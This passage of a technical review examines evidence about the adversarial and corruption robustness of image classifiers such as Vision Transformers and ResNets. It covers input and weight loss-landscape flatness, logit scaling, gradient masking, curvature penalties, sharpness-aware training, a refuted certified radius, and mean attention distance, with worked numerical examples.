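The experiment's budget of 0.002 was about a quarter of one brightness step. The common test budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, on pixel values from 0 to 1, are about 16 and 31 times larger. If the original image had whole grey levels, saving the attacked version as an 8-bit file would round every pixel back to its original value. The experiment therefore measures the loss landscape extremely close to each image. A model with a gentle slope there could still have strong curvature and do badly at the usual budgets.

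A loss curve along an attack's path also doesn't show the shape of the loss surface, because its horizontal axis measures steps rather than distance. Paul and Chen ran PGD with the optimiser Adam and a learning rate of 0.001. Adam's first step moves most pixel values by about the learning rate, almost regardless of the gradient's size, so a pixel value can reach the limit of 0.002 in about two steps. After that, the attack can only change which pixel values it raises and which it lowers.

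The two models' curves also follow different paths, because each attack follows the gradients of the model it targets. The highest loss on a path is a lower bound on the highest loss in the permitted region. A fast rise therefore proves that high losses exist nearby, but a slow rise may mean either that the surface is flat or that the attack took a poor route, for instance because its steps were the wrong size or the gradients were noisy. Several random starts, more steps and a second kind of attack would help to distinguish these explanations, but Paul and Chen report only one attack at one budget.

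They also do not report how many of the 100 images the models misclassified after the attack. Both models classify the chosen images correctly before the attack, but they may differ in confidence, which affects the loss.

### A flat landscape without robustness

If a two-class classifier's score (logit) for the true class is 2 higher than its score for the other class, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.127. Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises the margin to 20 and lowers the loss to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. But the ranking of the classes stays the same for every image, so the decision boundary doesn't move and the same perturbations fool the model.

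Dividing the logits by 10 also leaves the boundary where it was. The table gives the loss of all three versions as an attacker reduces the original margin from 2 to −1, with the label changing at 0:

| Original margin | Loss, original logits | Loss, logits × 10 | Loss, logits ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.000000002 | 0.598 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.00005 | 0.644 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
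| −1 | 1.313 | 10.000 | 0.744 |

The model with the enlarged logits looks almost perfectly flat if the attack budget only allows the margin to fall to 1, but by far the steepest if it allows a margin of −1. The model with the reduced logits looks fairly flat throughout, even as its predicted label changes. All three models are equally robust, so their loss curves differ only because their confidence does.

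This is a serious problem for Paul and Chen's comparison because their set-up does not ensure that ViT L-16 and BiT m-r101x3 have the same logit scale. The slower rise in the ViT's loss may reflect real robustness, a difference in confidence, or both. Counting the misclassified images at several budgets would settle much of the question, because rescaling the logits does not change which images a model misclassifies.

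### Gradient masking

Enlarged logits can also make an attack fail. At a margin of 2, reducing the margin by a small amount raises the loss by 0.12 times that amount. After the logits are multiplied by 10, this slope is nearly six million times smaller. In exact arithmetic, an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient would still work on the two-class model, because multiplying by a positive number does not change signs. But computers usually run networks with numbers of 32 bits or fewer. If we multiply the logits by 100 instead, the wrong class has a probability of about $e^{-200}$, which rounds to zero in 32 bits. The gradient is then exactly zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the model appears completely robust.

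This is an example of gradient masking, in which gradients are too small or noisy to guide an attack, so the model looks more robust than it is. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences built in a way that necessarily causes gradient masking, and lists three types. The first shatters the gradient, for example with an operation that has no usable derivative. The second adds randomness to the network or its input, which makes the gradient random too. The third runs the image through many repeated computations, so the gradient vanishes or explodes.

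Masking misled many researchers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, developed an attack technique for each type and used them to circumvent seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper also urges others to use its evaluation approach to detect masking. The main warning signs are results that an effective gradient attack should not produce:

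- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- An attack that makes no use of the model's gradients succeeds more often than one that does.
- Random perturbations within the budget cause errors on images where PGD finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- The attack fails on some images even with an unlimited budget, which would allow it to replace the whole picture.

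Masking can occur without these signs, so their absence does not prove that a model is robust. The last two are easy to check by repeating the same attack with larger budgets.

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) found that attacks caused more errors when they maximized the difference between the logits of the wrong and the true class instead of the cross-entropy. The gradient of this difference does not vanish when the model is very confident.

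### Making the surface less curved

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues went beyond comparing finished models and changed the landscape on purpose. They first fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-18 on adversarial images and found that the curvature of its loss fell sharply. To find out whether lower curvature was the source of the robustness or a by-product, they designed a training penalty, called CURE, that targets curvature without using the loss on attacked images:

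$$L_r = \lVert \nabla\ell(x+hz) - \nabla\ell(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $z$ is a direction of unit length along the signs of the gradient, which tends to be a direction of high curvature. The penalty is large when the gradient changes a lot over the distance $h$. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies, with a 20-step PGD attack and a budget of 8/255:

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
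|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Gradient masking does not seem to explain the gain. Using 100 PGD steps instead of 20 reduced the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and an attack that estimates the gradient from outputs alone did no better than PGD. Qin and colleagues later tested a published CURE network with a stronger attack that targets every wrong class in turn, and 37.6% of the network's predictions were still correct.

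This is much better evidence that curvature plays a causal role than two loss curves, though it does not isolate curvature completely. The penalty acts on all the weights and lowers clean accuracy by more than 11 points, so other properties of the network probably changed as well. CURE also scores 4 to 7 points below adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that effects beyond the second order, or poorly chosen settings, may explain the difference.

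### Making the surface more linear

Qin and colleagues measured how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\epsilon,x) = \max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\left|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top g\,\right|.$$

No permitted perturbation can therefore change the loss by more than $|\delta^\top g| + \gamma$. A linear surface can still be steep, so this bound is small only if both $\gamma$ and the slope are small. Unlike a surface plot, the definition covers every direction, but the researchers had to search for the maximum with PGD, so they may have underestimated it.

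The measure also detects the enlarged logits, as long as the budget is large enough to cross the decision boundary. When the original margin falls from 2 to −1, the original model's loss is about 0.8 higher than the straight-line prediction. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises this difference to about 10.

Qin and colleagues used $\gamma$ to study adversarial training with weak attacks. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. With one or two steps, $\gamma$ was around 10, the loss surface was jagged, and accuracy under their strongest attack was 0%. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. Training against weak attacks had made those attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples.

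A network trained with $\gamma$ added to the loss and only two search steps reached 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training. Since both methods used equally short searches, this is good evidence that penalising non-linearity prevents this kind of masking.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with the full method, which also penalises the slope, kept 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% after adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was also higher (72.7% against 69.2%). The team tested only 1,000 images, but the 7.3-point gap in accuracy under attack is more than three standard errors even if the two models' errors were independent. At 16/255, the new method no longer had an advantage. Its accuracy under attack was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 51.2%, compared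 with 64.1%.

The choice of attack affected which method looked better. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training led by 54.4% to 53.3% under a weaker attack, but linearisation led by 51.1% to 48.8% under a stronger one. A ranking based on a single, fairly weak PGD attack could therefore have been wrong, though both differences are small.

### How recent papers use the plots

Researchers still present surface plots as evidence of robustness, usually alongside attack results. Liu and colleagues describe the landscape of their adversarially trained network as "visibly flatter" than that of an earlier method, but give no number for flatness. The rise in CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, from 52.2% to 53.9%, is stronger evidence. Their tables also show why relying on PGD is risky. GAIRAT, an adversarial training method that weights some images more than others, had the highest accuracy of all the methods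 under 10-step PGD (60.6%) but the lowest under AutoAttack (40.3%).

You and Lee provide more support for their plots. They study fast adversarial training, which saves time by using one-step attacks, and replace its loss with an upper bound that penalises changes in the logits. Their plots compare two models on a single image, which they acknowledge is a limited view. They also average the largest Hessian eigenvalue over 1,000 test images, estimate the distance to the nearest successful perturbation, and run AutoAttack. For one fast method, FGSM-CKPT, the new loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.2% to 41.5%.

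A network can reduce a penalty on logit changes partly by shrinking its logits. This would flatten the plot and might lower the eigenvalues without moving the decision boundary, as in the example with logits divided by 10. The improvement under AutoAttack is therefore more convincing evidence of robustness than the flatter surface.

The new loss did not help every method. With FGSM-RS, which starts its one-step attack from a random point, using the new loss throughout training reduced ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.3% to 38.5%, and its clean accuracy from 84.3% to 71.1%. You and Lee suggest that FGSM-RS often finds poor adversarial examples, so the new loss may smooth the loss surface around perturbations that matter little to a stronger attacker.

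## How the loss changes when the weights change

Paul and Chen called ViT L-16's loss landscape smoother, meaning that its loss rose slowly as an attacker changed the image. Other researchers explain robustness through the weight loss landscape, which is flat if the loss rises little when the weights change by a set amount.

This kind of flatness can matter for robustness even though an attacker cannot change the weights. One reason is that the weights with the lowest loss on the training images are usually close to, but not the same as, those with the lowest loss on the test images. If the trained weights lie in a wide valley, they still give a low test loss, but in a narrow valley they may not.

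The other reason is that changing the input can have the same effect as changing the weights. If a model computes $wx$ with $w = 2$ and $x = 3$, raising either number by 10% gives 6.6. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, use a general version of this for a single layer:

$$g\big(w(\phi(x)+A\phi(x))\big) = g\big((w+wA)\,\phi(x)\big).$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features that enters the layer, $w$ is the layer's weights, $g$ is the rest of the network and $A$ is any matrix. A change in the features therefore has the same effect as a matching change in the weights. But a change in the weights applies to every image, while an attacker picks a new perturbation for each one, so flatness averaged over a dataset is weaker evidence of robustness than flatness at each image.

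### Eigenvalues, traces and loss rises

Let $L(w)$ be the average loss over a dataset. At a minimum the slope is zero, so a small change $\nu$ in the weights raises the loss by about

$$L(w+\nu)-L(w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu^\top H\,\nu,$$

where the Hessian $H$ now holds second derivatives with respect to the weights instead of the pixels. The largest eigenvalue of $H$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues, is proportional to the average curvature over all directions.

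Suppose two networks have two weights each. The Hessian of the loss has eigenvalues 4 and 1 in the first network and 2.5 and 2.5 in the second, so its trace is 5 in both. Moving the weights a distance of 0.1 in a random direction raises the loss by 0.0125 on average in both networks. Moving them the same distance in the worst direction raises it by 0.02 in the first network and 0.0125 in the second.

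The trace can be misleading when the weights are not quite at a minimum, because some eigenvalues may then be negative. Eigenvalues of 5 and −5 add up to zero, although the surface is far from flat. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) avoids this cancellation by squaring the diagonal entries of the Hessian before averaging them.

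Researchers can also skip the Hessian and measure the rise in loss directly. The average-case measure is the mean rise over random weight changes of a chosen size, and the worst-case measure is the largest rise a search can find. Unlike the Hessian, these measures cover a whole neighbourhood of the trained weights, but the result depends on the neighbourhood size the researcher chooses.

### Same function, different flatness

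Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, so that $f(x) = abx$. With squared loss at $x = y = 1$, halved to simplify the derivatives, the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Any pair of weights with $ab = 1$ is a minimum, and there the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1\\ 1 & a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its trace is $a^2+b^2$. The determinant is zero, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace.

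| Weights $(a, b)$ | Function | Hessian trace | Loss after adding 0.1 to $b$ | Loss after raising both weights by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $f(x)=x$ | 2 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| (10, 0.1) | $f(x)=x$ | 100.01 | 0.5 | 0.022 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same accuracy, adversarial examples and input loss landscape. Yet the second is about 50 times sharper when measured by the trace or the largest eigenvalue.

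Large networks have the same problem. Many use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In such a network, multiplying one layer's incoming weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 does not change the output. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used such rescalings in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* to show that Hessian-based sharpness can change while the function stays the same. As the last column of the table suggests, one remedy is to move each weight, or each layer, in proportion to its size.

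### Flatness of the adversarial loss

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, applied this remedy to adversarially trained networks. They measured flatness on the robust loss, the highest cross-entropy that PGD can find within the perturbation budget, because they did not expect flatness of the ordinary loss to correlate with adversarial robustness. Writing $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ for the robust loss, their two measures are

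$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w+\nu)\big]-L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{\nu}\,L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w+\nu)-L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w),$$

where the change to each layer $l$ must satisfy $\lVert\nu^{(l)}\rVert\le\xi\,\lVert w^{(l)}\rVert$. Lower values mean a flatter surface. For the average case they set $\xi$ to 0.5 and drew ten random weight changes. For the worst case they used a $\xi$ of only 0.00075, because the loss climbs very quickly in adversarial weight directions. They also attacked the images afresh for each new set of weights, since perturbations made for the old weights would underestimate the robust loss.

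Most of their networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Across all models, average-case flatness had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with robust loss. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.87. Worst-case flatness had a Pearson correlation of 0.54 with robust loss. Publicly released robust networks, many with other architectures, also had low robust loss and flat minima.

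The largest Hessian eigenvalue, by contrast, did not correlate with robustness. It was 1,990 for the baseline network, 505 when Stutz and colleagues scaled the weights up, and 7,936 when they scaled them down, but robustness did not change. Both changes in the eigenvalue are close to a factor of four, as we would expect from doubling or halving every weight without changing the function.

Here are some of their results, with errors measured under AutoAttack:

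| Training method | Test error | Training error | Average-case rise | Worst-case rise | Test error with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (baseline) | 62.8% | 10.7% | 1.21 | 6.48 | 54.6% |
| Label smoothing | 61.2% | 8.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 | 54.0% |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 46.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 | 56.9% |
| Weight clipping | 56.5% | 39.0% | 0.41 | 4.57 | 56.5% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3% | 43.1% | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6% |
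| AutoAugment | 54.0% | 47.9% | 0.49 | 0.69 | 53.5% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 43.2% | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% |

Label smoothing trains the network on less certain labels, Entropy-SGD is an optimiser that favours wide valleys in the loss, and weight clipping limits the size of the weights. In every row, both loss rises and the test error are lower than the baseline's.

The baseline misclassifies 10.7% of attacked training images but 62.8% of attacked test images. This gap comes largely from robust overfitting, in which robustness keeps improving on training images while getting worse on test images. In the baseline run, overfitting began shortly after epoch 60 of 150, and the loss surface became sharper at the same time.

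Early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best epoch, cuts the baseline's test error to 54.6%. With early stopping, the error for adversarial weight perturbation is only one point lower than the baseline's, and with 1,000 test images each error has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Entropy-SGD has the smallest average-case rise in the table, but its error with early stopping is 2.3 points higher than the baseline's. The flatness figures describe the final networks, not the early-stopped ones, though Stutz and colleagues found that early stopping also led to flatter minima. Much of the correlation between flatness and robustness may therefore reflect how far each network had overfitted. Flatness is a good sign that a network has avoided robust overfitting, but it is less useful for identifying the most robust of several early-stopped networks.

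The correlation also uses robust loss instead of the error rate, so confidence affects both of the quantities being correlated. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of $\ln 10$, about 2.3, while the overfitted baseline reached about 4 because it was confidently wrong on many attacked images. Stutz and colleagues found that lowering the robust loss has little effect on error while the loss stays above 2.3. Label smoothing, for example, nearly halved the average-case rise in loss but reduced test error by only 1.6 points. Measuring weight changes relative to layer size corrects for rescalings that leave the function unchanged, but not for larger or smaller logits.

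Surface plots of the same networks were confusing. Training with the Adam optimiser or smaller batches improved robustness, but the minima looked less flat. With adversarial weight perturbation, the loss surface looked flatter than the baseline's in random directions but very sharp in adversarial ones, even though the measured worst-case rise in loss was less than half the baseline's. The average-case and worst-case measures can also disagree. Weight clipping has a slightly smaller average-case rise than AutoAugment, but its worst-case rise is more than six times as large.

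### Do Vision Transformers have flat or sharp minima?

In *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) trained models on ImageNet from scratch and found that ViTs converge to "extremely sharp local minima", where the largest curvature is almost ten times that of ResNets. MLP-Mixers, which combine patches using fixed learned weights instead of attention, also had very sharp minima, so attention can't be the only cause.

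Park and Kim reached the opposite conclusion, that attention flattens the loss landscape, because the eigenvalues of their ViT were significantly smaller than those of their ResNet.

Chen, Hsieh and Gong studied ViTs trained without strong data augmentation, while Park and Kim trained both the ViT and the ResNet with a heavy mixture of augmentations. Park and Kim also used small models, mainly ViT-Ti and ResNet-50, and focused this part of their analysis on CIFAR-100. A ViT may well reach a sharp minimum with one training setup and a flat one with the other.

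The choice of loss also matters. Park and Kim computed the Hessian on augmented training images and included the penalty on large weights, because training minimises roughly this loss. They argue that measuring the loss on clean images without the penalty gives incorrect results. That is a good argument if the question is how easily a model trains, but the relevant loss for robustness is the loss on corrupted or attacked images, which neither team's comparison uses.

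The penalty probably does not explain the disagreement over eigenvalues. A penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, so if two models use the same $\lambda$, it cannot change which has the larger eigenvalue. But it can dominate a plot of the loss surface. Park and Kim's plot for Swin is an almost perfect bowl, and they explain that the penalty determines its shape because Swin has more parameters than their other transformers.

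They also computed eigenvalues on batches of 16 images instead of the whole dataset. Suppose one batch has curvatures of 10 and 0 in two directions and another has 0 and 10. The largest eigenvalue is 10 in each batch, but only 5 when the loss is averaged over both. Results from small batches therefore depend on whether different images produce steep curvature in the same directions, and the extent to which they do may differ between ViTs and CNNs.

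Even with identical data and batches, comparing the raw eigenvalues of a ViT and a ResNet could be misleading, because rescaling a network's weights can change its eigenvalues without changing the function it computes. A scale-invariant measure of the flatness of the robust loss, like the one Stutz and colleagues used, would better test whether flatness helps explain the robustness of ViTs.

Park and Kim's comparisons among ViTs avoid some of these problems. As they increased the number of attention heads $m$, the average positive eigenvalue fell roughly as $m^{-0.56}$, so doubling the heads reduced it by about a third. More heads also meant fewer negative eigenvalues. Their ViTs had many negative eigenvalues early in training, especially with little data, and they think this makes ViTs hard to train on small datasets. So a ViT can be hard to optimise even when the curvatures of its loss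 landscape are small.

### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced, changes the goal of training from a low loss at one point to a low loss throughout a neighbourhood:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\gamma} L(w+\Delta).$$

At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance $\gamma$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Chen, Hsieh and Gong found that, on ImageNet with simple preprocessing, SAM raised clean accuracy by 5.3 points for ViT-B/16 and 11.0 points for Mixer-B/16. They report that the resulting ViTs are more accurate and more robust than ResNets of similar size.

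These gains do not show that flatness makes ViTs robust. A model that gains 5.3 points of clean accuracy should also do better on corrupted images, so the comparison needs to control for clean accuracy by measuring effective robustness. SAM also changed the network's internal activity, and Chen, Hsieh and Gong trace the smoother landscape to fewer active neurons in the first few layers. Existing theory establishes a link between SAM and adversarial training only for linear models with Gaussian data, according to Yoo and Yoon (2025) in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*.

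Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, applies a similar idea to adversarial training. The method perturbs the images, then perturbs the weights to raise the loss further, and trains the network to withstand both. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, it cut test error under attack from 62.8% to 54.3% but raised error on attacked training images from 10.7% to 43.1%. The network therefore fits the training images less closely, which could reduce overfitting whether or not flatness matters. AutoAugment had a similar effect on both errors without perturbing the weights. When Stutz and colleagues made the weight perturbations too small, robust overfitting returned.

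Yu and colleagues trained networks with three families of activation functions, which bend the output of each layer, and compared the networks' accuracy under AutoAttack. One of the functions is softplus, $\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ln(1+e^{\alpha x})$, whose largest second derivative is $\alpha/4$, so a larger $\alpha$ gives a sharper bend. Accuracy peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and their measure of the loss's curvature with respect to the weights was lowest in the same range. The peak appeared with ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, with three kinds of adversarial training, and on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

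The rest of the design stays the same, but a gentler bend also limits what the network can learn, which Yu and colleagues give as the reason for the lower robustness below 4. They trained each version only once, and rescaling the weights can change their curvature measure. The experiment therefore links curvature to robustness but does not show that curvature is the cause.

Sharper models are sometimes more robust than flatter ones. Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025), in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, compared training one shared model across several machines with decentralised training, where each machine keeps its own copy and exchanges weights only with its neighbours. The decentralised models were flatter under weak attacks but sometimes sharper under stronger ones, where they still had higher clean and robust accuracy with large batches. Cao and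 colleagues suggest that the shared model was less robust in these cases because training had not minimised its loss as well, and they conclude that flatness is "not the sole determinant" of robustness.

The evidence is also mixed on whether flatness predicts ordinary generalisation, or accuracy on new images without an attacker. Petzka and colleagues cite a large study in which flatness predicted generalisation better than several alternatives, including the size of the weights. But *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later study, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023), as showing that sharpness often reflects training settings more than the quality of generalisation, and may not reliably predict performance on shifted data. If a setting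 such as the learning rate affects both flatness and accuracy, the two can be correlated in one group of models and unrelated in another.

### Flat minima as an explanation of data augmentation

Data augmentation improves robustness to many corruptions, and Yoo and Yoon explain this through flat minima. If an augmentation can produce every image within a small distance of the original, a network that fits all these images has a low loss throughout that region of image space. Yoo and Yoon argue that this region corresponds to a region of weight space where the loss is also low, so the minimum is flat. They also derive a tighter bound on the loss under distribution shift.

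The flatness theorem proves only that the least flat perfect solution with augmentation is at least as flat as the least flat perfect solution without it. Training finds just one solution in each case, and the theorem does not guarantee that the one found with augmentation will be flatter.

They tested the account on five augmentations. AugMix and PixMix blend pictures together, RandAugment applies random standard operations, and DeepAugment and StyleAugment redraw the image with another network. These are the results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, where lower numbers mean flatter minima or fewer errors:

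| Augmentation | Augmented images within 0.5 of the original | PAC-Bayes sharpness | Low-pass sharpness | Local sharpness | Corruption error | Error under $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 179.9 | 2.37 | 8.98 | 59.1% | 99.9% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 155.7 | 1.87 | 8.35 | 42.6% | 99.7% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 151.2 | 1.67 | 7.95 | 46.6% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 136.1 | 1.40 | 8.00 | 35.1% | 99.6% |
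| DeepAugment | under 0.1% | 71.6 | 2.38 | 13.49 | 62.3% | 100.0% |
| StyleAugment | 0.0% | 135.5 | 3.39 | 42.82 | 70.9% | 100.0% |

All three sharpness measures compare the loss at the trained weights with the loss nearby. The low-pass measure ranks the six models almost exactly as corruption error does, with only AugMix and RandAugment swapped. But DeepAugment, which has the second-highest corruption error, is by far the flattest model by the PAC-Bayes measure and the second sharpest by local sharpness. Whether the results support the flat-minima account therefore depends on the measure.

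Yoo and Yoon also claim that an augmentation improves robustness more when it produces more images close to the original. PixMix is a counterexample, since it produces far fewer close images than AugMix but has a lower corruption error. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment produce close images about equally often, yet DeepAugment improved the ImageNet-C score by 12.7 points and AugMix by less than 0.1. The kind of change an augmentation makes seems to matter at least as much as how close the resulting images are to the original.

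None of the augmentations gave useful protection against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, though several made the minima flatter by every measure. Flatness of the ordinary loss may come with corruption robustness but little adversarial robustness. This fits Stutz and colleagues' decision to measure flatness on the adversarial loss.

### Flat regions with wrong answers

Walter and colleagues found a reason why flatness cannot guarantee robustness. They studied relative sharpness, a simplified version of Petzka and colleagues' measure that multiplies the trace of the last layer's Hessian by the squared size of its weights. For one image and cross-entropy loss it works out as

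$$\kappa = \lVert w\rVert^2 \,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 for an undecided model, 0.18 for one that is 90% sure and about 0.002 for one that is 99.9% sure. The true label does not appear in the formula, so a confidently wrong prediction looks just as flat as a confidently right one.

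Walter and colleagues tracked sharpness during a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Sharpness rose to a peak, which they identify with the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The attack had moved the image into what they call the "Uncanny Valley", a broad, flat region where the model was confidently wrong.

Another experiment multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 and attacked CIFAR-10 images with a very small $\ell_2$ budget. With large factors, the loss barely changed at first, then rose sharply at a point that varied from image to image. Images with lower sharpness at the start usually had a wider flat region around them.

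Multiplying the last layer's weights only rescales the logits, so the experiment made the network's loss flatter without making the network harder to attack. Walter and colleagues accept that the flat regions are too small to keep the predicted label from changing. They use "local robustness" to mean that the loss stays nearly constant close to the image, not that the prediction stays the same under an attack of the usual size.

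They also derived a mathematical guarantee for this local robustness. If an image changes by at most $\delta$, the guarantee limits the rise in loss to

$$\frac{\delta^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa+\frac{\delta^3kmL^6}{24r^3},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the features can change with the image, $r$ is a lower bound on the length of the feature vector, $k$ is the number of classes and $m$ the number of features. Solving for $\delta$ gives a certified radius, a distance within which the loss should not rise by more than a chosen tolerance.

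In the September preprint *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) shows that this certificate is wrong. The expression contains $\delta^2$ and $\delta^3$ but no term proportional to $\delta$, which amounts to assuming that the loss has no slope at the image. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient over the dataset is zero, but the gradients for single images can still be large and cancel one another.

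The counterexample is small enough to check by hand. The training set contains the input $x = 1$ three times, twice with label 1 and once with label 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. The gradients of the three losses with respect to the difference between the two class weights are −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3, which add up to zero although none is zero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.00232, more than 210 times the rise of 0.000011 that the published expression allows. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the certified radius is about 0.03, yet this move of only 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

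Omitting the slope also matters in trained networks. Opazo tested five CIFAR-10 ResNets on 2,048 images, shifting their last-layer features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For shifts of up to 0.3% of the feature vector's length, the loss rose by more than the quadratic curvature term in every case. With a tolerance of 0.1, the radius based on curvature alone allowed too large a rise in loss for 24% of the model-image pairs.

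Opazo's other objection is that $\kappa$ can change even when the predictions don't. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same vector to every class's weights changes $\lVert w\rVert^2$ but no prediction. In the counterexample, the class weights 0 and 0.693 give the same probabilities as 10 and 10.693, but the second pair makes $\kappa$ about 446 times larger. Subtracting the average class weights before computing $\kappa$ solves this problem. In the networks Opazo trained normally, the effect raised $\kappa$ by at most about 12%.

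Opazo's paper refutes the certified radius and the treatment of uncorrected $\kappa$ as a property of the model's function. It does not dispute that $\kappa$ is a valid upper bound on the curvature it represents. The refutation also does not affect the measurements along the attack path or the explanation that confidence flattens the loss, because neither depends on the certificate.

A weaker form of the local guarantee survives as well. Opazo proves that if the features change by a vector $d$, the loss rises by at most

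$$\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert+\tfrac{1}{8}D^2\lVert d\rVert^2,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and $D$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. A confident, correct prediction has a small $g$, so its loss still cannot rise quickly at first. The bound is nearly exact for tiny changes, but for a change of 1% of the feature vector's length it is typically 38 times too high. Turning it into a guarantee for images also requires a limit on how fast the features can change with the image.

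Applying these results to ViTs would take further work. Walter and colleagues tested only CNNs, and they note that their argument for measuring only the last layer fails for transformers, because attention can add its own curvature.

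## Attention distance and effective receptive field

A model that combines evidence from distant parts of an image might still recognise a dog after noise has ruined the texture of its fur. Researchers use two measures of how far across an image a model gathers evidence. Mean attention distance applies only to models with attention, while the effective receptive field also applies to CNNs. Paul and Chen cite attention distance when they argue that attention is crucial to the robustness of ViTs.

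### How to compute mean attention distance

An attention head gives patch $i$ a weight $A_{ij}$ for every patch $j$. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance in pixels between the centres of the two patches. The head's mean attention distance on one image is

$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}A_{ij}\,d_{ij}.$$

The inner sum is the attention-weighted average distance from patch $i$ to the patches it attends to. The outer sum averages this over all $N$ patches, and we then average $D$ over many images. The class token has no position in the image, so we leave it out and rescale the other weights to sum to one.

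If a head attends equally to all patches, every weight is $1/N$ and $D$ is the average distance between two random patches. The average distance between two random points in a square is about 0.521 times the side, which is 117 pixels for a 224-pixel image. The average distance between patch centres in a 14 by 14 grid is almost the same, at 116.5 pixels.

A very different head can get the same score. Suppose each patch gives 49% of its attention to itself and 51% to the corner patch farthest from it. The average distance to that corner is about 228 pixels, so $D$ is again about 117, although each patch attends to only two patches in the whole image.

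A head can even have a larger $D$ when it attends to fewer patches. $D$ is about 161 pixels if every patch attends only to the top left patch, and about 86 pixels if every patch attends only to one patch in the middle. A large $D$ therefore does not mean that a head gathers information from a wide area. Plotting the share of attention at each distance would distinguish the first two heads, but detecting a head fixed on one patch also requires knowing which patches receive the attention.

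Attention distance also depends on image size. Attention spread evenly over a 384-pixel image gives a distance of 200 pixels, so distances measured at different image sizes are comparable only after dividing by the image width.

### Attention distance by layer and by training data

Dosovitskiy and colleagues computed the attention distance for each head of a ViT on 128 images. In the lowest layers, some heads already attended to most of the image, while others attended only to patches at or near the query patch. Distances grew with depth, and most heads in the second half of the network attended widely. In hybrid models, which put a ResNet before the transformer, the early heads were less local. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that local heads may do a similar job to a CNN's early layers.

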